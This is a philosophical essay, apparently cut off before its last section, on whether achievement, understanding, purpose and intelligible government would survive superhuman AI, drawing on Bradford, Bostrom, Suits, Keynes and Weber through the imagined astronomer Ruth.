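A mountaineer who reaches a summit where others have stood has still achieved something, and the same may be true of a mathematician who proves an old theorem unaided. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that *competently causes* a product. A process is difficult if it takes a good deal of intense effort, and a person causes a result competently if she knows enough about how her own activity is bringing it about. Someone who throws darts at a page of digits and happens to pick out the combination of a safe hasn't achieved anything by it, however much effort she put in. Bradford thinks achievements are good mainly because they exercise the will and the power of reasoning, so the product doesn't need to have any value of its own.

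Suppose Ruth wants to prove that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, counting zero as a square. For example, 15 is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved this in 1770, but she has never seen his proof. If she works at it for six months without looking anything up and finds a proof, she meets both of Bradford's conditions. Lagrange's proof has long been in libraries, so it is hard to see why it should matter that a machine now knows it too.

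If she gives up and copies out Lagrange's proof, she achieves little, because copying is easy. But if she spends a month working through it until she sees why each step is there, that is difficult too, and her work competently causes her own grasp of the proof. So she can achieve something even with full access to the answer, though she hasn't discovered a proof.

Ruth could also have partial help. Just knowing that the theorem is true helps her, because she won't spend a month looking for a number that breaks the rule. She might also ask a machine for a hint. It could tell her that when two numbers are each a sum of four squares, so is their product. Since every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes, she now needs to prove the theorem only for primes. That hint gives her a good part of the proof. The rest is still her own work, but it's a smaller achievement than Lagrange's.

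An obvious objection is that Ruth made things hard for herself on purpose. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) draw on earlier work on praise and accept that nobody earns more credit by making a task arbitrarily harder. Ruth spent six months on a proof she could have had in seconds, but whether that was arbitrary depends on what she was trying to do. She wasted her time if she needed the proof for something else, but if she was trying to find it by her own reasoning, asking a machine wouldn't have been a quicker way to do that. Orr Shalit, who found Lederman's essay depressing, recovered by taking his family on a circular walk. He points out that such a walk was already obsolete as a way of getting somewhere before people tamed horses, because it ends where it starts.

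Finding something out might still be worth more if people had to do the work themselves to get the answer. Another reader asked Lederman to imagine that an AI knew the answer to a famous problem about how long very small computer programs can run before they stop, but refused to tell anyone until a human had figured it out. Lederman doubted that needing to do the work would add much, since it seemed to him closer to a hard sudoku than to research. The people solving it would know that their work was necessary only because the AI was withholding the answer.

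The product seems to matter more than Bradford allows, too. Lederman describes William Shanks, who in 1873 finished calculating π by hand to 707 digits but had made a mistake at the 527th. Shanks then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the prime numbers up to 110,000, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could produce the table in a day. On Bradford's account, the correct digits were a real achievement, and the later machine didn't change how hard or how well Shanks had worked. Yet Lederman feels sad about him, and many people would. He gave his mornings to work that soon took almost no effort, and he can't have learned much about why π is what it is from writing down another hundred digits.

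### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm give the product more weight. They say an achievement is greater, other things being equal, when its product is more valuable, when the person's part in producing it is larger and owes less to luck, when she puts in more effort or gives up more for it, and when she does it freely. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three at work, and call the result an *achievement gap*.

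When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses whatever she used to achieve in it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs alongside machines. Some maintain the machines and resemble a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but is not the performance. Others carry out a machine's orders, like the Amazon warehouse workers who collect goods along a route that an algorithm has planned. Supervisors do best, but they can also lose some of their sense of achievement. The programmers who built AlphaGo were not responsible for its winning moves, which surprised them as much as anyone. A mathematician who steers an AI towards a proof may be in the same position if the AI supplies the key steps.

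Danaher and Nyholm present this as the reverse of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no person is properly to blame. Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, shares their concern about work but thinks the comparison rests on ambiguities. The two cases differ at least in that the victim of an accident has a claim to know who should answer for it, whereas nobody is wronged if there is no one to congratulate for a good result.

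Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, makes a more damaging objection. Danaher and Nyholm might mean only that automation removes some achievements, which is true but not alarming if it creates others. Or they might mean that people will have fewer opportunities for achievement overall. That would be alarming, but they would need to show that automation destroys more work with scope for achievement than it makes possible, and Scripter finds no such argument. He also thinks that warehouse workers who must follow an algorithm's route are a poor example, because they never had much opportunity for great achievements and what they have lost is better described as autonomy.

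This is a good reply about the next few years of paid work, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because in her world the machines are also better at whatever new tasks turn up. Danaher and Nyholm concede a point that helps her more. They count Lee Sedol's 18 world titles at Go as achievements because winning them took exceptional skill, even though they think his winning was neither good nor bad for the world. Ruth's rediscovered proof adds nothing to mathematics, but by their standard it can still be an achievement.

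Scripter also reports an argument by Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther about "striving gaps". They think part of a meaningful life is forming rational intentions to bring about valuable results, and that full automation of work would remove the opportunity to do this. Ruth can't sensibly set out to give the world a theory of galaxies that it already has. This seems to me the hardest version of the problem, because it affects her before she starts and she can't fix it with effort or skill.

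She can, however, sensibly set out to understand the theory herself. That won't happen unless she does something about it.

### Understanding it

Ruth can often rely on what other people know. If her pharmacist knows the right dose, she gets better without knowing it herself. But to understand something, she has to do some of the thinking herself. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and use the same sort of reason to reach the right conclusion about a new case.

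Suppose a machine tells a schoolboy that the outer stars of a galaxy move faster than expected because the galaxy contains a lot of unseen matter. He can now repeat the explanation, but he understands it only if he can also work out, for instance, what would happen if all the unseen matter were at the centre. (The stars' speeds would fall with distance from the centre, as the planets' speeds do with distance from the sun.) The machine can tell him that too, but there will be other cases, and at some point he has to be able to work them out himself.

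Kenneth Boyd objected in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that people do sometimes pass on understanding just by telling. If a neighbour says that the road is wet because a pipe has burst, the listener understands at once. That is true, but it works because she already knows how pipes and water behave and can connect the burst pipe to the wet road herself. With a theory of galaxies, she would lack most of the knowledge she needs to make such connections.

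So a machine's understanding can't diminish or replace Ruth's. Lederman thinks some understanding is good in itself, whoever got there first. He mentions a line in the Pali Canon, the Theravada Buddhist scriptures, which says that seeing the impermanence of things with wisdom turns a person away from suffering. It makes no difference to that person that the Buddha saw it earlier. Lederman doubts that understanding the chemistry of penicillin is good in itself, because its value lies mainly in what people can do with it, but he thinks understanding truths about mathematics or the nature of human existence might be.

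Some mathematicians have long said that the point of mathematics is understanding. One of Lederman's readers quotes the late William Thurston, a Fields medallist, who wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding" and compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Lederman loves Thurston's essay but isn't sure that it describes the profession. The mathematicians he has talked to more often tell him that they want understanding *and* that it matters whether they get it first. He finds little comfort in Thurston's idea because he was "trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it". I think this is a fact about his training, as he more or less says, and it explains why he would be unhappy without giving his grandchildren a reason to be unhappy too.

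If the argument about understanding is right, Ruth's colleagues can't understand things on her behalf any more than a machine can. If an explanation of galaxies ran to a thousand chapters, too long for anyone to master in a lifetime, a thousand astronomers could master a chapter each, but on Hills's account their combined abilities wouldn't mean that anyone understood the whole. But Ruth could still learn a few chapters well and get an outline of the others, which is roughly how scientists work now. Lederman says that he can't follow the details of the best work of his time, but that he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort.

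If the explanation is too hard for Ruth and not just too long, it doesn't help her that nobody else can do the understanding for her, because she can't do it either. She could turn to something easier. There is already far more mathematics and history that she could understand than she has years to spend on it, so if she wants understanding in general, she will never run out. But if she wants to understand galaxies, and the truth about them is beyond her, even an excellent course on the Roman Empire is only a substitute.

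Lederman's own arguments do least to remove this part of his dread. He takes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter the fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He thinks that in such a world he could no longer feel part of the great projects of the day. He replies that love, friendship and wonderful new art would more than make up for the loss of work. That may be so, but they would not restore his sense of being part of those projects.

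People also have a practical reason to understand things that machines already know. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI that carries out every task flawlessly but has no authority to choose the goals. People would still have to set those goals, ask for reasons and object when something was wrong, and they couldn't do this if they had forgotten how to judge the work. Yao's first example is a student who hands in a fluent essay but can't explain its main claim. The argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, which is an advantage, but it does depend on people staying in charge, and in Ruth's world they don't. It also gives her a better reason to study hospital budgets than to study galaxies.

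### Someone to ask

Many founders of modern science believed that God already knew everything they were trying to find out. Johannes Kepler wrote in 1599 that God had made people in his own image so they could share his thoughts. According to an essay in Nautilus, God's knowledge didn't discourage early scientists, and belief in a designer if anything gave them hope that there were rules to find. So a search can be worthwhile even if a greater mind already has the answer.

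But God hadn't told anyone the shape of Mars's orbit, so Kepler spent years working it out. He was the first person to know that it was an ellipse, and his work was useful to other astronomers, who had nobody to ask either, even if God already knew. Kepler also believed that the work brought him closer to a God he worshipped, who had given him a mind fit for it. Ruth has no reason to expect that her machines' theories will suit her mind, and she may not feel that learning them brings her closer to anybody.

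The *Nautilus* essay also imagines aliens landing with every scientific mystery already solved. It suggests that people would still have plenty to do. They would have to learn to communicate with the visitors, absorb their knowledge in stages, perhaps over generations, and argue about what the differences between the two bodies of knowledge meant. Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the twelfth century Gerard of Cremona travelled from Italy to Toledo to find Ptolemy's great work on astronomy, which he couldn't get in Latin. He learned Arabic, translated the book, and went on to translate dozens of others. Discovering that the Greeks and Arabs knew so much more than his teachers doesn't seem to have discouraged him.

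Gerard had a career because the books couldn't translate themselves. An alien library couldn't either, so whole professions could live on deciphering it. But Ruth's machines can put their results into her language, write an introduction at her level, and tell her which of her interpretations are wrong. If machines are better than people at nearly all intellectual work, they will also be better at interpreting what AI discovers, which is the job the essay expects people to take up. Unlike a library, the body of machine discoveries would also keep growing while people read it.

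A machine that answers questions is far better than a silent God or an undeciphered book for anyone who wants to understand. Ruth can tell it exactly where she got lost and ask for another example. The machine is a nuisance, though, to people who want to work things out for themselves. Kepler needed patience to keep working on the orbit of Mars, but he never had to resist looking up the answer. Ruth would have to resist every time she got stuck, perhaps for years, knowing she could get the answer just by asking.

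She might manage better in a group. SR, a reader who commented on Lederman's essay, remembered school mathematics contests fondly, for the friends as much as for the problems, and said that knowing someone had already solved the problems hadn't lessened his enjoyment. He suggested that groups of mathematicians might one day ignore what computers had proved and carry on as before, like the Amish. Their colleagues wouldn't give the answers away, and they could even be the first in their group to prove something. Lederman liked the idea of valuing mathematics this way but thought few people now working in the field did. He said he had written the essay partly to think through how it might feel to change.

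## What purpose would people have if nothing needed their effort?

The economist John Maynard Keynes worried about this question at the start of the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a century people in progressive countries would be between four and eight times better off, and that the struggle to get enough to live on would be over or nearly over. He thought evolution had shaped people for that struggle, so ending it would deprive them of their "traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown.

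Keynes's evidence that people would struggle with leisure was thin. He pointed to the wives of rich men in England and America, who no longer had to cook and mend but could find nothing they liked better. Most professions also shut those women out, so their boredom may have come from exclusion as much as from leisure. He thought the idle rich in general had failed to find a good way to live, but the people he described had "no associations or duties or ties", and that may have harmed them more than having money did.

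Keynes was roughly right about how incomes would grow, but wrong about how much leisure people would take. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, the philosopher guesses that people work about a quarter less than in Keynes's day, because they have used most of their extra wealth to buy more rather than to take time off. Keynes had seen part of the reason. Some needs, like hunger, are absolute, but others are relative, and a person satisfies them only by getting ahead of someone else. Two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht, however rich they become. People might therefore always want more, but that wouldn't keep them working once machines do every job better and more cheaply, because working would no longer earn them more.

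Keynes thought that for ages to come people would need some work to be contented, and that sharing the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week would be enough for most of them. In the long run he hoped they would care less about purpose. He made fun of the "purposive" man, who loves his cat only for its kittens, and the kittens only for the kittens they will have. He also said it would remain reasonable to strive for others after it had stopped being reasonable to strive for oneself. That would give comfortable people something to do, but only while others were still poor.

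### From shallow to deep redundancy

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), written as a series of imaginary lectures, assumes that superhuman machines don't destroy humanity, which Bostrom had warned they might do in an earlier book. It starts from a "solved world" in which nobody is poor or ill any more.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people might become unnecessary. In *shallow redundancy*, nobody needs people to do paid work. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them, and in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. Everyone else would have to live well without a job. According to a review by Hammerton (2024), Bostrom thinks this problem is relatively superficial and that societies could solve it with a culture of leisure that taught people to enjoy conversation, sport, nature, art and food. He told Cuthbertson,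 in *AI and the meaning of life*, that schools would need a new curriculum because the present one prepares children to be useful.

In *deep redundancy*, nobody needs human effort for any practical end, even in leisure, learning and care. Many hobbies have a practical purpose. A man who jogs to stay healthy has no reason to go out in the rain if tiny robots can condition his muscles while he sleeps. A woman who is learning Italian for a holiday can have a machine edit the language into her brain. Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in place. He wonders what would give a human life its shape if all these necessities disappeared.

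Ruth's world hasn't gone this far. She is no longer useful as an astronomer, but she still has to exercise if she wants to be fit and study if she wants to learn. That may stay true long after machines surpass people. Bostrom told Bi that downloading a skill would mean reading up to trillions of connections in a person's brain, working out what they encode, and changing them without changing the person's personality too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do it.

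### A dinner and a child

Suppose Ruth cooks dinner for six friends every Friday. She does it now because her friends have to eat, restaurants are expensive, she is good at it, and she enjoys it. In shallow redundancy, a machine kitchen could feed everyone for free, so her friends no longer need her to cook. But she is still learning to make better sauces, and she has all of Friday to practice.

Deep redundancy removes most of the remaining reasons to do things yourself. The machine cooks better food than Ruth does and can adjust it for a guest who should avoid salt. She could gain a chef's skill overnight without practice. If chopping onions calms her, a safe drug would calm her more. The machine might even be better at keeping the conversation going. If she cooks for good food, skill, calm or lively conversation, she no longer has a reason to do it herself.

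Her friends may still want to eat something because Ruth made it. Cuthbertson mentions a child's drawing for its parents as one of the few things a machine couldn't do better. An identical drawing from a machine would be no use to the parents, just as a perfect forgery of a letter from her brother would be no use to Ruth. But her friends have to really want her cooking, rather than eat it as a favour to spare her feelings when they would prefer the machine's lamb.

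Bringing up a child is a harder case, because a baby can't decline to take part. Few parents would mind if a machine changed nappies and spotted fevers early. They might mind more if it taught their daughter to read, and more still if it comforted her at night, even though it would never be tired or cross. Bostrom writes that with perfect technology a parent might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". If all that matters is how well the child develops, he seems to be right, and a loving parent should leave the care to the machine.

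Bostrom thinks other things count too. He told Bi that a relationship between two particular people has value, and that replacing one of them with a better robot would lose that value even if nobody noticed the switch. This is convincing for a four-year-old who already loves her father, but less so for a newborn, who could form her first relationship with the machine. For the newborn, the father has to claim that being loved by one's parents is part of a good childhood, not just a way to produce a healthy adult. That is plausible, but it justifies doing only some things himself, such as reading the bedtime story, and not tasks like diagnosing a fever.

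Even so, parenthood wouldn't fill the time. Chace, summarising Bostrom, points out that people in this future might live very long. Twenty years spent raising a child would be 2% of a thousand-year life.

### Five defences

Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against emptiness, each adding to the ones before. The innermost is pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* offers a better picture, a walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy a parent feels at the birth of a first child. The second is the texture of experience, meaning that the pleasure is about something, such as a beautiful painting or a truth of physics. People might eventually exhaust the great works of art, but Bostrom observes that small pleasures are easy to renew. Someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may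 be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

Neither of these supplies a purpose, because a purpose requires an aim that directs what a person does. Ruth could have both while lying on a sofa. They compensate for having no purpose, perhaps very well.

The third ring is activity done for its own sake, such as dancing or strolling by a river. This gives Ruth something to do, but she might have no aim when she strolls. If she decides to walk the whole river from source to sea, she has moved to the fourth ring, *artificial purpose*, which is an aim a person adopts to have something to strive for. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and a machine could put it there at once, so the golfer's aim has to include a rule about how she may get it there.

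The fifth ring consists of social and cultural ties. In Bostrom's schematic example, Ruth cares whether her brother gets what he wants, and he wants her to do something herself, so a machine can't do it for her. Bostrom thinks traditions often work like this, since sending robots to perform a family's rituals wouldn't keep the tradition going. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, says a couple would be disappointed by a wedding speech that a guest had a machine write, even if it was very good.

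The fourth and fifth rings both supply purposes, but only the fifth makes anybody's effort necessary. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suspects that this is a trick, since one person could vow to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, and the climber would then have someone to save. The reviewer is right that this is gimmicky, because the first person created the misery just to give the second a job and could end it by dropping the vow. But Ruth's brother doesn't want her company in order to keep her busy. He would want it even if she had plenty else to do, so she has as good a reason to visit him as she ever had.

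This defence holds only as long as people go on wanting each other. Bostrom expects some artificial companions to be more charming than most human beings, and he wonders whether a generation that grew up with them would regard the preference for real people as a hang-up. Greenberg replied that a conversation would lose much of its point for him if the other party wasn't conscious. Bostrom suspected that people might stop thinking about whether it was. If he is right, Ruth's great-nephew might have no reason to mind that nobody particularly wanted to see him.

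Bostrom also hopes that people would notice reasons they now overlook. He compares these "quiet values" to the stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. He thinks it would be odd to put much weight on honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape while people still have to fight injustice and disease, but that people in a solved world would be right to care about such things more. This is hard to judge without knowing what the other quiet values are, since his examples are mostly things that some people already care about a good deal.

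The remaining question is whether such a life would be meaningful or just very pleasant. Hammerton explains that Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces some. People in a solved world couldn't meet that condition if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than anyone has now. He then offers his own theory, on which this is enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that intense beauty and pleasure might make up for a shortage of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. His optimism is therefore unproven, since a reader who agrees with Metz could accept every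 detail of the solved world and still think that people there had made a bad exchange.

### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that only artificial purposes would be left, and he welcomed this. The hero of his 1978 book *The Grasshopper* comes from Aesop's fable, in which an ant stores food all summer while a grasshopper sings and then starves. The book contrasts the ant's ideal of work with the Grasshopper's ideal of play (Research Outreach, 2020). Suits's Grasshopper would rather die than work, and he spends his last days explaining why to his disciples.

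Suits defines playing a game as trying to bring about some state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules must forbid more efficient means, and the player must accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. A mountaineer's goal is to stand on the summit. Anyone could describe that goal without mentioning mountaineering, so Suits calls it "prelusory", meaning before the game. The rules forbid helicopters, and she accepts this because otherwise there would be no climb. A soldier who walks up the same mountain because his helicopter has broken down isn't playing, since he would fly if he could. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's shorter version: "Playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

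The Grasshopper then describes a utopia in which people instantly get whatever they want. Machines provide all the goods, science is complete, and a perfected psychology has removed everyone's troubles with each other. Nobody has to do anything for the sake of something else. People could still enjoy themselves, but if they wanted to strive for something, they would have to find obstacles they didn't need to overcome, which would count as playing games on Suits's definition.

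Two of his utopians get bored. John Striver decides to build a house with hand tools, although a machine could make him one instantly. William Seeker wants to solve a scientific problem without looking up the answer, much as Ruth might rediscover an old proof. Suits says that carpentry and science have become games for these men, because they have chosen a worse method for the sake of using it. He thinks that game-playing is what people would do if they had no troubles, and so it shows what all the work was for.

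Suits's definition is very good, but his claim about utopia goes too far. When Ruth cooks for her brother because he wants her to, only her cooking will give him what he wants. She isn't choosing an inefficient method to have something to do, so by Suits's definition she isn't playing a game. She isn't playing one when she chats with him or listens to music, either. Suits could answer that in a real utopia her brother wouldn't want anything from her that he didn't already have. But people who wanted nothing from each other would be worse off than Ruth's family in at least one respect, which makes this an odd feature for a utopia.

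Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that scholars of games often quote the book's short definition of a game and leave out the rest, including its strange ending. The Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses and that solved problems need solving again. They outlaw the machines, and in time everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival.

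### Purposes that anyone can drop

The utopians in the vision raise a common objection, that a purpose people take up just to have one may seem too weak to build a life around. If Ruth takes up golf to give herself an aim, she can quit at any time and nothing will go wrong.

Suits replies that games are the only kind of striving left to people who have everything, and that games have an advantage over work. A bricklayer who works only for money would rather have the money without laying the bricks. In a game, the effort is part of what is worth having, so a golfer who got the ball into the hole without playing would have gained nothing. He would add that golfers take golf seriously while they are playing it. Ruth is free to stop, but while she plays, the rules limit what she may do.

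John Danaher, who had worried about machines taking away people's achievements, gives a fuller answer in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks paid work is bad for most people and they should welcome its end, but that machines would threaten human flourishing if they took over the rest of life too. He considers two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to stay useful. In a "virtual utopia", they give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to low-stakes activities, many of them games. These needn't take place on a computer, so a chess club in a church hall would count.

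Danaher prefers the virtual utopia and argues that much in it would be real, although the stakes would be small. A chess player becomes more skilful, can show courage or generosity at the board, and can make real friends at the club. He also sees no sharp line between games and ordinary life, where people already spend years pursuing things that matter mainly because other people agree they do.

These are good answers to the charge that artificial purposes are fake. They also show that being able to drop an aim isn't the problem. Ruth chose astronomy and could have left it in any year of her career, but nobody would say she lacked a purpose during that career. Somebody would have been worse off if she had stopped, though, and artificial purposes can give her aims without making her matter to anyone by themselves.

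Other people can change that. Suppose she joins a string quartet as the cellist. The four took up music for fun, and a machine could play every part better. But if she leaves a week before their concert, the others can't give the concert they wanted, even with a machine in her chair, because they wanted to play with her. She chose this aim freely, but now she can't drop it without letting them down. Marriages and promises also start with a free choice, and few people think that makes them unreal. Most games that people care about for decades also involve commitments to others, which suggests that Bostrom's fourth and fifth defences are much stronger together than apart.

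Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in two years, and the winner would be whoever never missed a session. This would spoil the contest for spectators. It would matter less to an amateur who wants to lift more than she did last year, since she still has to do the lifting for the forecast to come true. The problem seems much smaller for musicians in a quartet, who aren't competing.

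### Leaving people something to solve

Some writers would rather keep a few real problems than invent artificial ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now well known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wrote a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 about what a good future would be like to live in, a subject he called *fun theory*. In one essay he imagines people who spend their time on computer games because machines do all the work. The games take effort, so somebody writes programs to help with the hard parts, and the logical end of this is a person staring at a screen that tells her she has won.

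Yudkowsky concludes that a good future would remove drudgery and horror but keep difficulty, and that people's choices should have real consequences. A machine that arranged every detail of their lives for the best would leave them nothing to decide. He would prefer it to improve the background conditions, much as a good law does, and let people make what they could of them. He has a similar complaint about the Culture, the rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where artificial Minds make the important decisions. He finds it sad that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. On that view, people should have thought harder before building Ruth's machines, and playing chess would not fix the problem.

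It is hard to say which problems a kind machine should leave for people to solve. It shouldn't leave children with leukaemia just to give doctors work. It might leave the leaking roof of Ruth's local theatre, which is a real but bearable problem, since the people of the town would get wet if they didn't mend it. But they would know that the machine could mend it in an hour, and they might resent its withholding help to improve their characters. It would be better if they had voted to do without the machine. Anyone who got wet would then have had a say in the decision, even if she had voted against it.

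Bostrom's book mentions something similar in passing, and the Astral Codex Ten reviewer prefers it to his other suggestions. A solved world could contain zones where the technology doesn't work, so someone who fell into a crevasse there would really die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she changed her mind and screamed for help. If the machines rescue her, the danger was never real, and if they don't, they are letting someone die who wants to be saved. Fun theory has the same problem on a larger scale. The worse the consequences of failure, the more people's efforts matter, and the harder it is to justify machines not helping. Fun theory works best for moderate problems whose harms fall on the people who chose to keep them.

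Grey and Segerie credit the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the idea of *ikigai risk*, the danger that people will survive and prosper but lose their purpose. They list it alongside the risks of extinction and of suffering on an enormous scale. They mention that people might respond by creating artificial constraints that keep them relevant, or by finding new kinds of purpose in working with AI. They then ask whether artificially preserved meaning would be authentic enough to satisfy people.

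The term is useful because it names a bad outcome that leaves everyone healthy and rich. But under its definition, the risk arises when machines are better than humans at everything meaningful, and being outperformed isn't enough to take away a purpose. Almost everyone is already worse than somebody else at everything they do. In Japan, a person may say that her *ikigai* is her grandchild or her vegetable garden without meaning that she is better than everyone else at caring for them. The risk is greater for someone who lives for what her work produces, and it depends on whether what machines produce can replace it.

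Working with AI is a promising remedy only as long as people contribute something. After that, they would be like a three-year-old helping to bake, who has to be kept away from the oven. The child enjoys herself because she thinks she is helping, but an adult in her position would know that she wasn't.

### Was it ever about being needed?

Several critics think Bostrom's question comes from a narrow part of humanity. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (Overcoming Bias) that it reflects the values of left-wing academics in rich Western countries. People in other times and places wanted honour, victory over their enemies, or descendants as numerous as the stars, and Bostrom's book offers them little. Hanson also expects far-future culture to have moved on from Bostrom's values. This is fair, although some of the older ambitions fit a solved world quite well. Honour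 depends on what other people think, so a machine can't make it for anyone, and contests for it would give people plenty to do, though it's unclear whether they would be happier.

Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose. Bostrom mentions this only briefly, but the reviewer thinks it is a stronger answer than his main ones. Keynes would probably have agreed, since he hoped people would learn to enjoy things for their own sake rather than for what they lead to. If they can, having nothing they need to do is a problem only until they learn. But that is a lot to ask of someone like Ruth, who has spent thirty years looking forward to the next set of observations. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* objects that people who could change their own desires wouldn't stay like Ruth for long, in which case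 nobody would still have the problem Bostrom's book describes.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* in The Free Press in May 2025. They expect AI to bring great prosperity, but also a crisis about what human beings are. They think their own children and grandchildren will have to learn to live well without being the cleverest creatures around, and to avoid becoming demoralised. This is likely to be hardest on people who have always thought of themselves as clever, because other people are already used to not being the cleverest.

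First Things' *AI as Liberation* gives a religious version of that reply. It argues that modern societies have taught successful people to measure their worth by their careers. A young doctor who sees a machine read a scan faster than she can put on her coat may lose her prestige, but on this view her worth never depended on it, because God created her in his image. The essay draws on the computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who thinks that people with no work to do will turn to religion. People have to pray, read Scripture and gather each week with friends and neighbours themselves, because a machine can't worship for them.

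The Astral Codex Ten reviewer asks how long worship would last as a purpose. A superhuman intelligence might find out which religion is true. If none is, worship loses its object, and if one is, going to church might become as routine as paying taxes. The reviewer also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. But believers also pray to give thanks and praise, and they would have more to be thankful for in a solved world. Nor do most religions treat doubt as essential to worship, since the saints in heaven are supposed to worship without it. So a believer has a purpose that machines can't take over, provided her belief is true or at least nobody disproves it. An atheist could keep up her grandmother's customs out of respect, as Bostrom suggests, though that seems a lesser purpose.

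Love doesn't depend on being useful, or on what the machines find out about God. But people mostly show love by doing things for each other, and many of those things are worth doing only because the other person needs them. A mother whose son has grown up and left home loves him as much as ever, but she may miss making his lunch.

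## What would it be like to be governed by decisions nobody can follow?

In his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber asked an audience in Munich to think about a man riding a tram. Unless he is a physicist, he has no idea what makes it move, but he doesn't need to know, because he can count on it to get him to work. A hunter who makes his own spears knows far more about the tools he lives by. Weber concluded that scientific progress hadn't increased most people's knowledge of the conditions they lived under, but had led them to believe "that if one but wished one could learn it any time" (translation quoted in Ethika Politika, 2017). They no longer thought that mysterious forces ran their lives, so they didn't try to win over spirits by magic. Weber called this the *disenchantment* of the world.

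First Things' *Science, Disenchantment, Meaning* points out that disenchantment is an attitude, not a proof that science has explained everything. The belief is also more modest than it sounds. The passenger could learn how trams or banks work, but he would never have time to learn about everything he depends on. Even if he is hopeless at physics, he can believe that some engineer understands the tram.

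Superhuman machines could make even this last belief false. Suppose a machine sets housing policy in the city where Ruth, the imaginary astronomer, lives. It decides where to build, how far rents may rise and who gets each subsidised flat. After ten years, rents have fallen by a third and nobody sleeps on the street. Ruth's brother applies for a flat near hers, and the machine offers him one across the river. He asks why, but no official or professor can tell him. The decision may depend on too many considerations for anyone to read, or on concepts that no human can form.

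He could go on believing that some expert somewhere understands the policy, but then his world would make sense to him only because he was mistaken. If he knows the truth, he is back in something like the world before disenchantment. The machine's decisions still come from calculation rather than from a spirit, though no person could do the calculation. But tenants who can't work out how to get a good flat may start applying on Tuesdays because a cousin who applied on a Tuesday got one. They can still count on the housing, as the passenger counts on his tram. How much they have lost depends on what they can't find out.

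### How, what for, and whether anyone can object

Perhaps Ruth's brother knows that the city asked the machine to house everyone within a year of applying, but not *how* sending him across the river helps. People put up with this kind of ignorance all the time. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Few patients minded, because they knew what it was for and could tell whether it worked.

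Not knowing what a decision is meant to achieve would be worse, because people couldn't tell whether it had worked. Suppose two machines' policies have had identical results so far, but one machine is trying to keep rents low and the other is trying to move older people out of the centre to make room for workers. After ten years of falling rents, residents still couldn't tell which machine was running their city. Publishing the calculations might not help, since people could check every sum without learning why the total mattered.

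Any housing policy has to pursue a goal that residents disagree about. The philosopher John Gray, in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, argues that deciding what counts as a problem is already a value judgement. A rising divorce rate looks like family breakdown to one person and like freedom for women to another. When cafés open on a run-down street and the old tenants leave, some residents see a success and others a disaster. A machine can predict who will leave, but the prediction doesn't settle who is right. Gray concludes that conflicts of value don't have technical solutions. A machine might still weigh the two sides more fairly than a council would, but it would be choosing between them, and the losers would have good reason to want to know what it chose.

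Ruth's brother may also be unable to *contest* the decision, and understanding it wouldn't necessarily help. A clearly written law could deny flats to left-handed people and allow no appeal. He could contest a decision without understanding it, by pointing out that he uses a wheelchair and the flat has stairs, or by voting to take control of housing away from the machine. Voters often throw out governments whose economic policy they couldn't explain. But he would probably argue his case badly, since he wouldn't know which facts mattered.

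### Is anything wrong if the results are good?

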